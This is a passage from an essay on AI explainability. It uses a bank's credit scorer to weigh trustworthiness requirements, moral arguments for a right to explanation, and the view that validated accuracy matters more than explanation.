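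The third difficulty is about accuracy. Kästner and colleagues call the link between explanations and trustworthiness theoretical. Psychologists can find out whether a person feels justified, but whether her belief would in fact be justified is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Experiments in which explanations fail to raise trust therefore do not count against this link. But Kästner and colleagues assert the link only for accurate explanations, and whether a particular method explains a particular scorer accurately is an empirical question.

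Bigdeli et al. warn of fairwashing, in which explanations make an unfair system look fair. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) sets out two criteria for robust explanations and reports failures to meet one or the other in existing studies. According to the paper, it is still an open question how strongly meeting both criteria correlates with credible results.

The internalist notion of justification makes the problem worse. An invented letter may look as sound to an applicant as a faithful one. If only grounds accessible to her own mind count, the invented letter could justify her belief equally well, so the justification condition alone would not exclude it. Kästner and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their definition leaves room for an answer. An unfair hiring system does not work properly even if it meets its specification and, by the same reasoning, neither does a scorer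 that gives applicants false reasons. Faithfulness then belongs to condition (a), and the bank has to test for it.

### Trustworthiness requirements

Like "the scorer shall be explainable", the requirement "the scorer shall be trustworthy" has to be broken down before it can be tested. *Ontology-Based Modeling and Analysis of Trustworthiness Requirements* (2020) does this with an ontology, a formal account of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. It proposes trustworthiness requirements as a new class, needed because AI systems are taking over tasks that call for human judgement, such as deciding on loan applications.

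Amaral, Sales and colleagues describe the account of trust behind this work in *Modeling Trust in Enterprise Architecture*. A person trusts something relative to a goal. Her trust consists of her intention to reach the goal, her belief that the thing has the necessary capability, and her belief that its vulnerabilities will not get in the way. If she is trusting a person or an organisation, her trust also includes a belief about the other party's intentions.

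Suppose a loan officer wants to lend only to people who will repay. If she trusts the scorer, she believes that it can tell good risks from bad and that gaps in its data will not spoil the result. The first belief, about capability, suggests that the bank should set a requirement on accuracy, and the second, about vulnerability, suggests one on how the scorer handles missing data.

In the 2020 paper, Amaral and her co-authors also want engineers to identify the signals that a system must emit "to gain and maintain trust". An explanation could be such a signal. Their emphasis differs from that of Kästner and colleagues, who would have the bank build a scorer that deserves trust even if nobody trusts it. The two approaches are compatible, because Amaral and her co-authors aim for "well-placed trust", but a team that concentrated on signals could specify a convincing panel for a mediocre scorer.

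Amaral, Guizzardi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthiness Requirements*, turned the approach into a method for eliciting and analysing requirements. The group applied it with the Central Bank of Brazil to Pix, the country's instant payment system. Guizzardi, Amaral and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned on Applying an Ontology-based Approach to Engineer Trustworthiness Requirements*, report that to be trustworthy, Pix had to work around the clock, transfer money instantly, be easy to use and be transparent, as well as provide security and privacy. They also found that such requirements can change once a system is in operation, and so need constant monitoring.

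Transparency was one of several things that made Pix trustworthy. This fits the idea that explanations contribute to trustworthiness without guaranteeing it. Guizzardi and colleagues report, as evidence for the method, that the Pix experts they interviewed had a positive overall impression of it. Moving money is also a different task from judging borrowers, so the case gives little evidence of how well the method would work for a credit scorer. The latest version of the ontology, *ONTrust* (2026), lists requirements engineering and trustworthy AI among its applications.

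Other requirements engineers have taken up trustworthiness more recently. RETRAI (2025) was presented as the first workshop in the field devoted to requirements for trustworthy AI systems. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, treat trustworthiness as a property that emerges in a particular context and is hard to specify without a structured approach. They propose combining two existing approaches, one organised around the documents a project produces and the other around different perspectives on a machine-learning system.

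In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) explicitly choose to focus on trustworthiness, a property of the system, over trust, a human attitude. They write about AI agents that produce more code than any developer can read. They suggest that developers instead inspect selected evidence, such as whether the agent had defensible reasons for its main decisions and stated its uncertainty. A loan officer with forty files cannot redo the scorer's work either, so the panel should show her what she needs to decide whether to rely on the score. Aleti and colleagues offer this as a vision for research and do not test whether developers who inspect selected evidence catch as many faults as those who read the code.

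### Whether explainability is still a means

On this view the bank still values explanations for what they bring about, but it now wants them to provide good grounds for beliefs about the scorer. Letters that give applicants such grounds can succeed without changing their trust, or even by lowering it if the scorer is bad. But explanations remain as replaceable as they were when the goal was trust. For example, an audit could replace them if it gave every stakeholder equally good grounds.

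Kästner and colleagues treat trustworthiness itself largely as a means. They recommend it because designers can control it, because it leads to better consequences and because it produces lasting trust. Trust was also marketing's original goal, but their argument supports that goal only for a scorer that deserves trust.

Some authors tie explanation to trustworthiness more closely. Kästner and colleagues quote one work's claim that an ideally trustworthy system must provide an accurate, graspable and permissible explanation. On this view, explanation is part of ideal trustworthiness, so no audit could replace it. Aleti and colleagues also include explainability among the dimensions of trustworthiness, but they doubt that lacking any one dimension makes a system untrustworthy in every context.

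Because the phrase "works properly" is vague, explainability can also be closely tied to trustworthiness in another way. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant a loan on the basis of an accurate score and will not tell her why, though its audit is spotless. She has good grounds to believe that the scorer estimates risk well, but she may still think that a lending system works properly only if it gives reasons to the people it turns down. If she is right, the bank owes her an explanation, and evidence of accuracy cannot replace it.

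## The view that explainability is a requirement in its own right

Several philosophers agree that the bank owes a refused applicant its reasons, even when her score was accurate. Requirements engineers have a more practical argument. So many people need to understand the scorer, for so many purposes, that a requirement listed under trust or accuracy would leave most of them out. This argument is about what belongs in a specification, and it can succeed even if explanations are valuable only for their effects. Some of the philosophers go further and claim that explanations would be worth giving even without those effects.

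### A quality with its own test

The engineering argument goes back to Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*. They observed that people who demand explainability often don't make clear what they mean by it. They investigated how engineers could elicit, specify and verify it as a quality requirement, and sketched an approach for a hypothetical hiring scenario. Their long-term aim was a standard process for certifying that a system is explainable. Under such a process, a system could fail for lacking explainability even if it had passed every other test.

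They made explainability checkable by tying it to a target group. Their definition, as Leue and colleagues quote it, requires an explanation to make "any representative" of the group understand the matter in question. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, which two of the same researchers wrote, describes a representative as someone with the knowledge and abilities characteristic of the group. If a navigation system marks an accident on the map to explain a detour, the explanation does not fail just because one driver cannot read the symbol. The bank could likewise test its refusal letters on typical applicants and pass them even if one reader is baffled. The result then depends largely on whom the bank considers typical. If it assumes that its applicants are fluent readers, the letters could pass even though many customers cannot understand them.

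The test is whether people understand, not whether they feel that they do. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* also warns against judging understanding by its effects alone. An engineer who receives the fix for a bug can repair the program without understanding what was wrong. Similarly, an applicant who stops complaining after reading her letter may have understood it or given up.

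Leue and colleagues add the goal of the explanation, such as a user's trust, to the definition as another variable. A team that has to name a goal for every explanation is treating explanations as means. But the information must still contribute to understanding, so a letter that produced trust without understanding would not meet the definition. They also treat explainability as a top-level requirement, with nine others below it, including correctness, timing and scope.

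### What users said

Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, asked software users whether they wanted explanations. In late 2018, 107 people, 90 from Brazil and 17 from Germany, completed an online questionnaire in which they had to imagine that a navigation system suggested an unfamiliar route for a journey they had made before. For a smartphone app, 72 of the 107 said they would be interested or extremely interested in an explanation. Twenty also used a navigation system built into a car, and 19 of them said the same about the built-in system.

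Most participants wanted to decide when to see an explanation. Seventy-one wanted explanations only on request, and 30 only when something exceptional happened. Four wanted both, and two wanted none.

The researchers also asked about advantages and disadvantages, and coded the answers into statements. Of 231 statements about advantages, 47 were about understanding the system better, 25 about using it more easily and 17 about trust. Trust was the most common reason in the company guidelines that Balasubramaniam and colleagues studied, but it made up only 7 per cent of these users' statements about advantages. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different questions, but it suggests that a bank that offers explanations to win trust may be doing so for a reason its customers seldom have in mind.

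Of 177 statements about the disadvantages of explanations, 48 were about unnecessary information, 35 about explanations being annoying or tiresome, 28 about explanations interfering with use of the software, and 24 about explanations making the software harder to understand. Chazette and Schneider call explainability a double-edged sword because explanations can improve or harm the same quality, such as usability, depending on how designers build them.

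These figures are weak evidence about credit scoring because the participants were confident with technology and were imagining a detour rather than a refused loan. They also gave up nothing by saying yes to an explanation, the "why-not mentality" that Obaidi and colleagues warn about. Chazette and Schneider themselves cite an earlier study, based on interviews and diaries, in which people rarely wanted explanations from services such as YouTube, Amazon and Facebook. They argue, plausibly, that if people want explanations even from simple software, explanations may also be useful in more complex systems, but their survey did not test this.

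### The catalogue of affected qualities

Chazette then worked with Brunotte and Speith to find every quality that explainability might affect. Their 2021 catalogue draws on the same 229 papers as their definition. They found 104 of these by manual search and 125 by following citations backwards and forwards. They coded the passages that connected explainability with another quality and noted whether the effect was good or bad.

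They checked the results in two expert workshops, one in which philosophers and psychologists discussed the definition and one in which seven participants from requirements engineering discussed the effects. Before they met, these seven received sketches of systems and the list of qualities without the plus and minus signs, and had to say how explainability might influence each quality.

The catalogue lists 57 qualities. If the papers' and experts' signs are counted together, explainability has only positive effects on 36 of them, only negative effects on 7, and both on 14. The table shows nine entries, with examples adapted to the bank.

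| Quality | Papers | Experts | How explanations might affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | + | + | A developer sees that the scorer treats a blank income field as zero |
| Auditability | + | + | An auditor can check which inputs moved a score |
| Learnability | + | + | A new officer learns how to use the scorer |
| Decision justification | + | + | The stated grounds support a refusal, or reveal that nothing does |
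| Stakeholder trust | + and − | + | Good grounds reassure an applicant, while bad or confusing ones put her off |
| Privacy | + and − | − | Reasons reveal which inputs are linked to sensitive facts, but may also disclose personal data |
| Security | + and − | − | Officers learn how the safeguards really work, but so do fraudsters |
| Trade secrets | − | − | Competitors learn how the bank scores people |
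| Development cost | − | − | Somebody has to build and maintain the explanations |

The papers report that explainability can either increase or decrease stakeholders' trust, although the requirements engineers expected only an increase. Chazette and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to unwarranted trust, which an explanation may rightly reduce. They add that a bad explanation can damage trust even in a good system.

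A plus sign in the catalogue means that the researchers found a positive effect described in the literature. It does not show how large the effect is or whether anyone measured it, so the 36 positive entries can't all be counted as experimental results. Some entries also overlap. Debugging, correctness, testability and verifiability are listed separately, but a developer might regard them as parts of one job.

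### The argument from many ends

Still, the catalogue makes it hard to believe that explainability serves only trust. It supports an argument for giving explainability its own place in the specification:

1. Different people need to understand the scorer for different ends. Developers want to find bugs, auditors to inspect it, officers to learn how to use it, and applicants to contest refusals.
2. Something else might serve each of these ends. Automated tests find bugs, for example, and a training course teaches officers.
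3. No single alternative serves all of them.
4. So if explanations turn out not to serve one end, or if something else serves it better, the other ends still justify them.
5. A team that records explainability under only one end may drop it when that end no longer justifies it.
6. Therefore the specification should list explainability separately.

The catalogue has no entry for contesting decisions. The closest is decision justification, because an explanation can reveal that a decision was not justified. The European Commission's guidelines directly connect explanations to contesting decisions.

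In the bank's goal model, these ends would appear as several "help" links from the task "show refused applicants the main reasons". The catalogue also has "hurt" links, including to trade secrets and development cost, so explanations can serve many ends and still not be worth having overall.

One objection is that serving many ends makes explainability more instrumental, not less. Cash buys more things than a bus ticket does, but it is still worth having only for what it buys. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021) traces the need for explainability to stakeholders' interests, goals and demands, such as having fair systems. Chazette and colleagues also call it a means to transparency, accountability and trustworthiness.

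The objection shows that the argument cannot establish that explainability is valuable in itself. But it is not a reason against listing explainability as a separate requirement, just as it would not be for maintainability, which engineers specify only because it keeps the cost of later changes low.

The third premise is easier to challenge. Even if no single alternative serves every end, automated tests, an outside audit, a training course and an appeals office might together do everything the bank wanted from explanations. The best reply is that parts of this package would themselves need explanations. An appeals officer who cannot find out why the scorer refused an applicant can only guess whether it made a mistake. An auditor who discovers that the scorer refuses too many self-employed people has to find the cause before anyone can fix it. The reply is weak for the training course, which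 could teach officers how to use a score without covering how it was produced.

Another difficulty is that different people need different explanations, so no single explanation serves every purpose. The argument therefore supports a group of separate requirements, each with its own audience and test, more than it supports the single requirement "The scorer shall be explainable". Engineers treat security similarly, specifying encryption and access control separately under one heading.

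### Needs beyond the model's reasoning

Applicants and officers may also need explanations of things other than the score. In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) surveyed 84 people about the three programs each had used most recently. They asked participants what had confused or frustrated them and what they would like to know, then looked for needs for explanation in the answers. They did not ask whether participants wanted explanations, to avoid prompting them to say yes.

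They found 315 such needs. Half were about interaction, such as how to set up an email filter. Another 30 per cent were about the system's behaviour, including error messages and unexpected results. Only 15, or 4.8 per cent, were about an algorithm and its output, the usual subject of research on explainable AI. The rest were about specialist terms and other elements of a particular system, privacy and security, and the user interface.

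Droste, Deters and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Peeking Outside the Black-Box*, using an imagined case from dermatology. A doctor and a patient use the same software to classify a suspicious patch of skin. The doctor wants to know why the system suggests one diagnosis and not another. The patient may first need to know how to take a suitable photograph, what the medical terms mean and what happens to the picture afterwards. If she photographs the patch badly, the system may misdiagnose it, and an explanation of the model's reasoning would not tell her how to take a better picture.

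A loan applicant could likewise be unsure whether "income" on the form means before or after tax, and the bank could reject her because of a wrong answer. If the bank specifies only explanations of scores, it will miss this need. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) also reports that explanations can address interaction, privacy and security, domain-specific elements and interfaces, as well as unexpected behaviour.

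The survey covered messengers, office programs and streaming services, so its proportions probably do not hold for credit scoring, where a refused applicant has an obvious reason to ask about the algorithm. The researchers also had to infer many of the needs. They counted one participant's complaint about unclear names for certain settings as a need for explanation, but clearer names might have served that person better. Chazette and Schneider similarly write that good usability design aims at software that needs no explicit instructions.

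Widening the term this far gives explainability more purposes, but many of them already belong to usability or privacy, which makes a separate entry harder to justify. If the bank already requires that applicants can complete the form without errors, a second requirement to explain the word "income" may add little. The case for a separate entry is strongest for needs that no other entry covers, such as knowing why the bank refused a particular application.

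### The case for a functional requirement

In a vision paper, Habiba and colleagues call explainability a functional requirement and work towards a taxonomy that combines the legal perspective with those of end users and machine-learning engineers.

Other studies support their position. Most of Chazette and Schneider's respondents wanted explanations on request, which a system can provide only if somebody has built a function for it. According to the 2021 catalogue, generating explanations takes new components, which cost money and make the software more complex. A team would normally treat such components as functions when planning and budgeting.

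Explainability is also at risk of neglect. Chazette and Schneider conclude from the literature that developers rarely address complex quality requirements of this kind during development, and that such requirements are difficult to fix late in a project. A missing function is easier to notice. If the specification says that the scorer shall produce a list of reasons with every refusal, and no list appears, the fault is clear without a study of applicants' understanding.

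But an explanation function can work perfectly and explain nothing, for example when the letter lists the reasons as database field names. A system can also be explainable without such a function. Suppose the bank replaced the scorer with a printed card that an officer uses to add up points for ten questions. A trained officer could understand any score by reading the card, so a separate explanation component would add cost but little understanding.

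An explanation function is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for explainability. The bank will in practice need one for a scorer that learned its rule from thousands of past loans. It will also need the quality requirement, because only that requirement makes the function's success depend on whether it produces understanding.

### Reasons as something owed

Under the engineering arguments, the bank would have no reason to explain a refusal if the explanation served nobody's purposes. But according to the 2021 catalogue's entry on ethics, explanations may help people make ethical decisions, and giving one can also be seen as an ethical matter in itself.

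The political philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from a theory on which rights protect important interests. A right limits what decision-makers may do when the limit is necessary to protect a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, and when its cost is tolerable. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

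1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to adapt their behaviour to the rules.
2. This interest is morally important in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary, where some people have power over others who cannot simply leave.
3. Opaque decisions seriously threaten it.
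4. To protect it, people need causal and normative explanations based on rules. A causal explanation shows how the rules led to the decision, and a normative one shows what is supposed to justify them.
5. Providing these explanations has a tolerable cost.
6. Therefore people have a right to them.

At the bank, a causal explanation might be that the applicant fell below the cut-off because she had missed two payments and had debts above half her income. She could then pay off a debt before applying again, or point out that one of the missed payments belonged to someone else. A normative explanation might be that the bank counts missed payments because people who miss them default more often. She could then argue that the rule fits her badly if she missed both payments while in hospital.

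Whether the second premise covers a bank is debatable. The applicant can try another lender, whereas nobody can choose another tax office. But if every lender within reach uses a similar scorer, she will face much the same rule at the next bank, and few people can buy a home without credit. Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), an interview about the right to explanation, begins with banks that use AI to deny people credit.

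Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the moral reasons such arguments give for wanting explanations call for something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. The scorer, for example, may combine hundreds of inputs in a way that corresponds to no rule a person could state, and it contains no justification for why missed payments ought to matter.

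Vredenburgh's defenders can answer part of this for the bank. People at the bank chose the data, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, so they can justify those choices even though the scorer cannot. The causal explanation is harder to provide, because engineers often approximate an opaque model with a simpler one and explain the approximation. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses the criticism that such methods merely rationalise a decision after the fact. If an inaccurate approximation led an applicant to pay off the wrong debt, she would be less able to protect her interests than if she had received no explanation.

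The bank could avoid the approximation by using a simpler model, but this makes it harder to defend the premise that the drawbacks of explainability are tolerable. The 2021 catalogue reports that inherently explainable systems may predict less accurately. Applicants would be among those harmed, because a less accurate scorer will refuse more people who would have repaid. Whether the drawbacks are tolerable depends on how much accuracy the bank would lose, which it can find out only by building and testing both models.

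Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, and hopes this will secure what people had sought through explanation. Good outcomes would give the applicant a correct decision more often, but would not enable her to argue her case. The proposal therefore secures what people want from self-advocacy only if they want it solely to get better decisions.

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject the right more broadly. In *No right to an explanation* they distinguish several versions of it, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained and a right based on public reason, roughly the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms everyone could accept. They conclude that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no such right. According to MINT Research (*Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2025), they find a general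 right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, but accept that explanations sometimes serve important moral functions. The bank could agree with them and still decide that a refused loan calls for an explanation.

### Moral arguments that name a further end

Vredenburgh argues on moral grounds that explanations matter because they protect self-advocacy. She does not claim that they have value apart from what they make possible. Her argument differs from the argument for trust because it claims that explanations are *necessary* for self-advocacy. If Vredenburgh is right, a friendly telephone line could not replace letters that let the applicant argue her case, unless the person on the line told her the reasons, which would still be an explanation from the bank.

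Joshua Brand, an AI ethics researcher at Télécom Paris, explicitly treats the moral worth of explanations as instrumental. He argues that explanations let people justify what they do in morally important situations. Being able to justify an action helps make them responsible for it, and responsibility is part of keeping meaningful human control over AI. This argument is more about the loan officer than the applicant, because an officer who signs a refusal without knowing the grounds for the score can say only that they followed the computer's recommendation.

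*Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, by MINT Research, summarises Seth Lazar's argument that governing power is legitimate only if people can widely know about it and challenge it if need be, which opaque computer systems may make impossible. On this argument, both the public and the person affected by a decision need explanations. The argument applies most clearly to government agencies. A private lender could reply that it sells loans and does not govern anyone, but this reply becomes less convincing as more of the population depends on the same few lenders.

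In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) prefer to treat explainability as a moral duty, which they say gives a more complete moral picture than rights do. If explanation is only a right that applicants may claim, the bank might satisfy it by answering those who ask, whereas a duty to explain may require the bank to write to applicants who don't know they can ask. However, calling explainability a duty does not settle whether it is valuable in itself, because some duties, such as testing brakes, matter only for their results.

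### Value apart from effects

In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Nathan Colaner argues that explanations are valuable in themselves, because systems that nobody can explain may be dehumanising. He separates the question of why explanations are valuable from the technical question of how to produce them and from the question of what kind is worth having. He accepts the usual view that explanations are valuable for results such as fairness, trust or accountability, but offers three arguments that they also have intrinsic value, based on participation, knowledge and actualisation.

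The idea behind the argument from participation can be filled in for the bank as follows:

1. To treat someone as a person, the bank must let her take part in decisions that matter greatly to her life, and not simply process her.
2. She cannot take part in a decision whose grounds are hidden from her.
3. So if the bank hides its grounds, it fails to treat her as a person, whatever else happens as a result.
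4. Explanations are therefore valuable in themselves as part of treating her properly.

Suppose the bank correctly refuses an applicant, the decision is final, and she is about to move abroad and will never apply there again. An explanation will not change her trust in the scorer, and she has no mistake to correct. Colaner's position gives the bank a reason to explain its refusal even to her. Vredenburgh's argument gives the bank much less reason in this case, because she has nothing left to advocate for. It could still support a general rule that covers her, since the bank cannot know in advance which applicants will need an explanation.

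One objection is that the first premise covers too much. A spam filter also processes people's messages without involving them, and hardly anyone thinks it treats the senders as less than human. The premise avoids this objection only if it is limited to decisions that matter greatly, and its defenders then have to say which decisions those are. The limited premise would probably cover refusing someone a mortgage but might not cover refusing them a larger overdraft.

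The third and fourth steps are open to a different objection. If explanations are valuable because they show respect, then respect seems to be a further end, and a personal meeting or a sincere apology might show it just as well. Colaner's defender can reply that giving someone reasons is itself a way of respecting her, not a means of producing respect, much as keeping a promise is a way of being honest. This is a good reply if the bank would be disrespectful in withholding its reasons, however kindly it behaved otherwise. Someone who thinks that a courteous refusal without reasons wrongs nobody will not accept it, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

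If "dehumanising" means that people feel dehumanised, researchers could test the claim by asking applicants how they felt with and without being given reasons. But the argument would then depend on an effect, and anything else that made applicants feel better would serve equally well. To support the view that explanations have value apart from their effects, the argument has to be about how the bank treats the applicant, even if she does not mind.

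If the argument succeeds, it changes what the bank must do in two ways. First, the letter must give the real reasons for the decision, even if the applicant could never tell them from invented ones, because invented reasons would not let her take part in the decision. A concern for trust alone would not require this. Second, the bank must also explain its decisions to successful applicants, because the scorer processed them too. An applicant who received a loan at a high interest rate might want to know why as much as one who was refused.

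## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

A bank can find out how often its credit scorer is right without explaining any score, by running it on loans granted five years ago and checking which borrowers repaid. Some philosophers and medical researchers think that such evidence should decide whether people use an AI system, and that demanding explanations can do harm. Their case is strongest against people who want explanations only for their effects, because testing may produce those effects more directly.

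### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues from examples in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. When London wrote in 2019, they had prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain. Theory has sometimes been a worse guide than results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

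London accepts that explanations are valuable where people understand the relevant causes well, as engineers do when they design a bridge. Much of medicine lacks such knowledge, so a plausible explanation may be wrong, but a careful test can still show that something works. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can explain it, they will miss some diagnoses and order some needless tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients outweigh those errors.

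Lending resembles medicine more than bridge-building. Lenders know that people miss payments after losing a job or falling ill, but they cannot tell from an application who will lose a job. Credit scoring therefore has to rely on associations in past loans.

London wants far more evidence than one accuracy figure. On this view, regulators should approve a system for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers should test it on data from varied settings, compare it with current practice in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep auditing it afterwards.

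London applies this to a well-known case in which a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Researchers took the prediction as a reason to prefer a more transparent model that they could correct. He replies that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needed that care.

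The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose it calls seasonal workers after every missed payment, and they default less often as a result. The scorer will rate them as low risk, which is correct only while the calls continue. A manager who planned to stop the calls would not learn this from tests on past loans. Someone has to see that seasonal work lowers the risk score and ask why, and an explanation is one way to see it.

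### What validation would settle at the bank

If the bank sets aside 20,000 past loans that the scorer has never processed, it can check whether about one in five borrowers with a score of 20 per cent defaulted. It can also compare the scorer with its own officers, calculate separate error rates for self-employed people, and repeat these tests each year. The bank could not learn any of this from the reasons attached to individual scores, because every score could come with sensible reasons and the scorer could still be wrong too often.

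Records of past loans include only people the bank accepted, so they do not show how many refused applicants would have repaid. The comparison with drug trials suggests that the bank could fill this gap by lending to a small random sample of applicants whom the scorer would refuse and recording how many repay. This would cost money, but it would reveal more about wrongful refusals than refusal letters do.

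Like an audit, such tests cover the scorer as a whole. A refused applicant could not learn from them whether her refusal was a mistake, whether someone else's missed payment was in her file, or which debt to pay off before applying again.

### Decisions that need no explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to any general principle that AI must be explicable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. For example, he expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but does not mind if she cannot say why she suddenly started dancing.

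Many AI systems make harmless decisions. When a bank's fraud detector blocks a card until the customer confirms a purchase, a false alarm is annoying, but the customer has the final say. Robbins thinks only the detector's performance matters. He says the same of a program that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and detected arrests 30 seconds faster on average. A rule that every AI system must explain its decisions would prevent this program from being used.

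Robbins argues that this program cannot cause harm, because if it misses an arrest the operator is no worse off than without it. But he acknowledges in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no arrest unless the program reports one, and could then miss arrests they would once have caught themselves.

By Robbins's argument, the bank must still explain its refusals. He uses declining a loan as an example of a decision that needs an explanation, and he concludes that opaque machine learning should not make it, however well it performs. The bank could instead automate the decision with rules written by people.

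He also thinks that explaining a machine-learning system defeats the purpose of using one. An explanation helps a bank officer overrule a bad score only if she knows which considerations are acceptable. If she knows that, the bank could write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

This argument is too simple. The bank may know that debts and missed payments are acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count, which the scorer learns from past loans. An officer can also recognise that an applicant's height is a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. Robbins's argument is stronger against a scorer with hundreds of unfamiliar inputs. If the explanation cited the hour someone applied, the officer might not know whether to accept that as a reason.

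### Reliability as a reason to believe

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if they come from a reliable process, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff are justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose a program recommends because the program is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculations.

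They take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. The right-hand column applies them to the bank.

| Indicator | What the bank might do |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Run the scorer on cases with known answers, and compare its scores with what borrowers did |
| Robustness analysis | Change the model's assumptions and see whether the results hold |
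| History of successes and failures | Study how similar scorers have performed elsewhere |
| Expert knowledge | Ask experienced lenders to assess the scorer and its results |

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation tools can justify trust in an AI system. Such a tool is often a second program that describes the system, and it may be just as opaque. It could leave out an input that mattered, and a doctor looking at its diagram would not know.

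The bank could, however, test the explanation tool too. If the tool reports that a score depended on debts, analysts can change the debts and see whether the score changes. By the reliabilist's standard, they are justified in believing the explanations of a tool that passes enough of these tests. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as a further indicator of reliability. Their objection is also weaker against a model simple enough for people to read without a second program.

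They do not claim that a reliable result is enough to decide what to do. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors might both believe it, yet one gives antibiotics at once to be safe and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Likewise, two banks could accept the same 20 per cent estimate and one refuse the loan while the other grants it. A refused applicant can therefore ask her bank to defend its cut-off, and the bank can answer without knowing how the scorer works, although it cannot then explain why her estimate was 20 per cent and not 10. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They also discuss the gap between justified belief and justified action.

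### Explanations of a single case

The medical researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that existing explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on data similar to what the developers used and on data from elsewhere, and they caution against making explainability a requirement.

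They accept that explanation methods can help people study a model's general behaviour. But when an explanation concerns a single patient, the user often cannot tell whether it makes sense and has to rely on intuition. For example, a heat map may highlight the kidney in a scan. The doctor will probably assume that the program recognised a kidney, but it may have reacted to something else in the same pixels.

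Later work on medical images supports their doubts. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported in 2022 that heat maps performed worse than human clinicians. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still finds that explanations are unstable, often reflect the model's reasoning poorly, and lack clinical validation.

Their objection has less force against explanations of credit scores. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that an entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning, while a single pixel means nothing by itself. A doctor who learns that glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense. A credit file is more like a health record than a scan, and a loan officer knows what "two missed payments" means.

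But clear inputs do not guarantee a correct explanation. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that different methods can give inconsistent explanations of the same model. If one method attributes the decision to the applicant's debts and another to her missed payments, the bank must find out which is right before it writes to her. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explainability should become a moral or legal requirement only if it meets certain conditions, and that it often does not meet them. Under the policy Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, the bank would not have to send the applicant a reason it could not vouch for, but she might receive no reason at all.

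### A reply on the critics' own terms

Stefan Buijsman (2026) answers these critics in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. As he reads them, they hold that a way of making decisions is justified if it produces the right outcomes often enough. He grants this for the sake of argument but replies that good outcomes often depend on explanations.

His first argument is that a person usually stands between the system's output and the final decision. For a simple choice between granting and refusing a loan, the effect is easy to calculate:

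*right decisions = right scores + wrong scores corrected − right scores overridden.*

Suppose the scorer is right on 90 files out of 100, and an officer working alone would be right on 80. With the scorer's help, she corrects 4 wrong scores but overrides 16 right ones. She then makes 90 + 4 − 16 = 78 right decisions, fewer than she would have made alone. Buijsman cites an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with help from a system that was 86 per cent accurate.

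This shows that the bank needs to measure more than the scorer's accuracy, but it does not show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He suspects they failed because they did not give people real understanding, and he cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make answers easier to check did help. The bank could also train its officers better or remove them from the process. London's proposal still largely holds, because a trial comparing the bank's final decisions with and without the scorer would reveal the problem.

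Buijsman's second argument concerns mistakes that people correct over time. An applicant may complain that the bank used wrong data, lacked some information or reasoned badly. A list of the data may be enough for the first two complaints, but she needs to know the reasoning to make the third. A nurse might agree that she has moved house three times in four years but object to the scorer treating this as a sign of instability, because her employer moved her each time.

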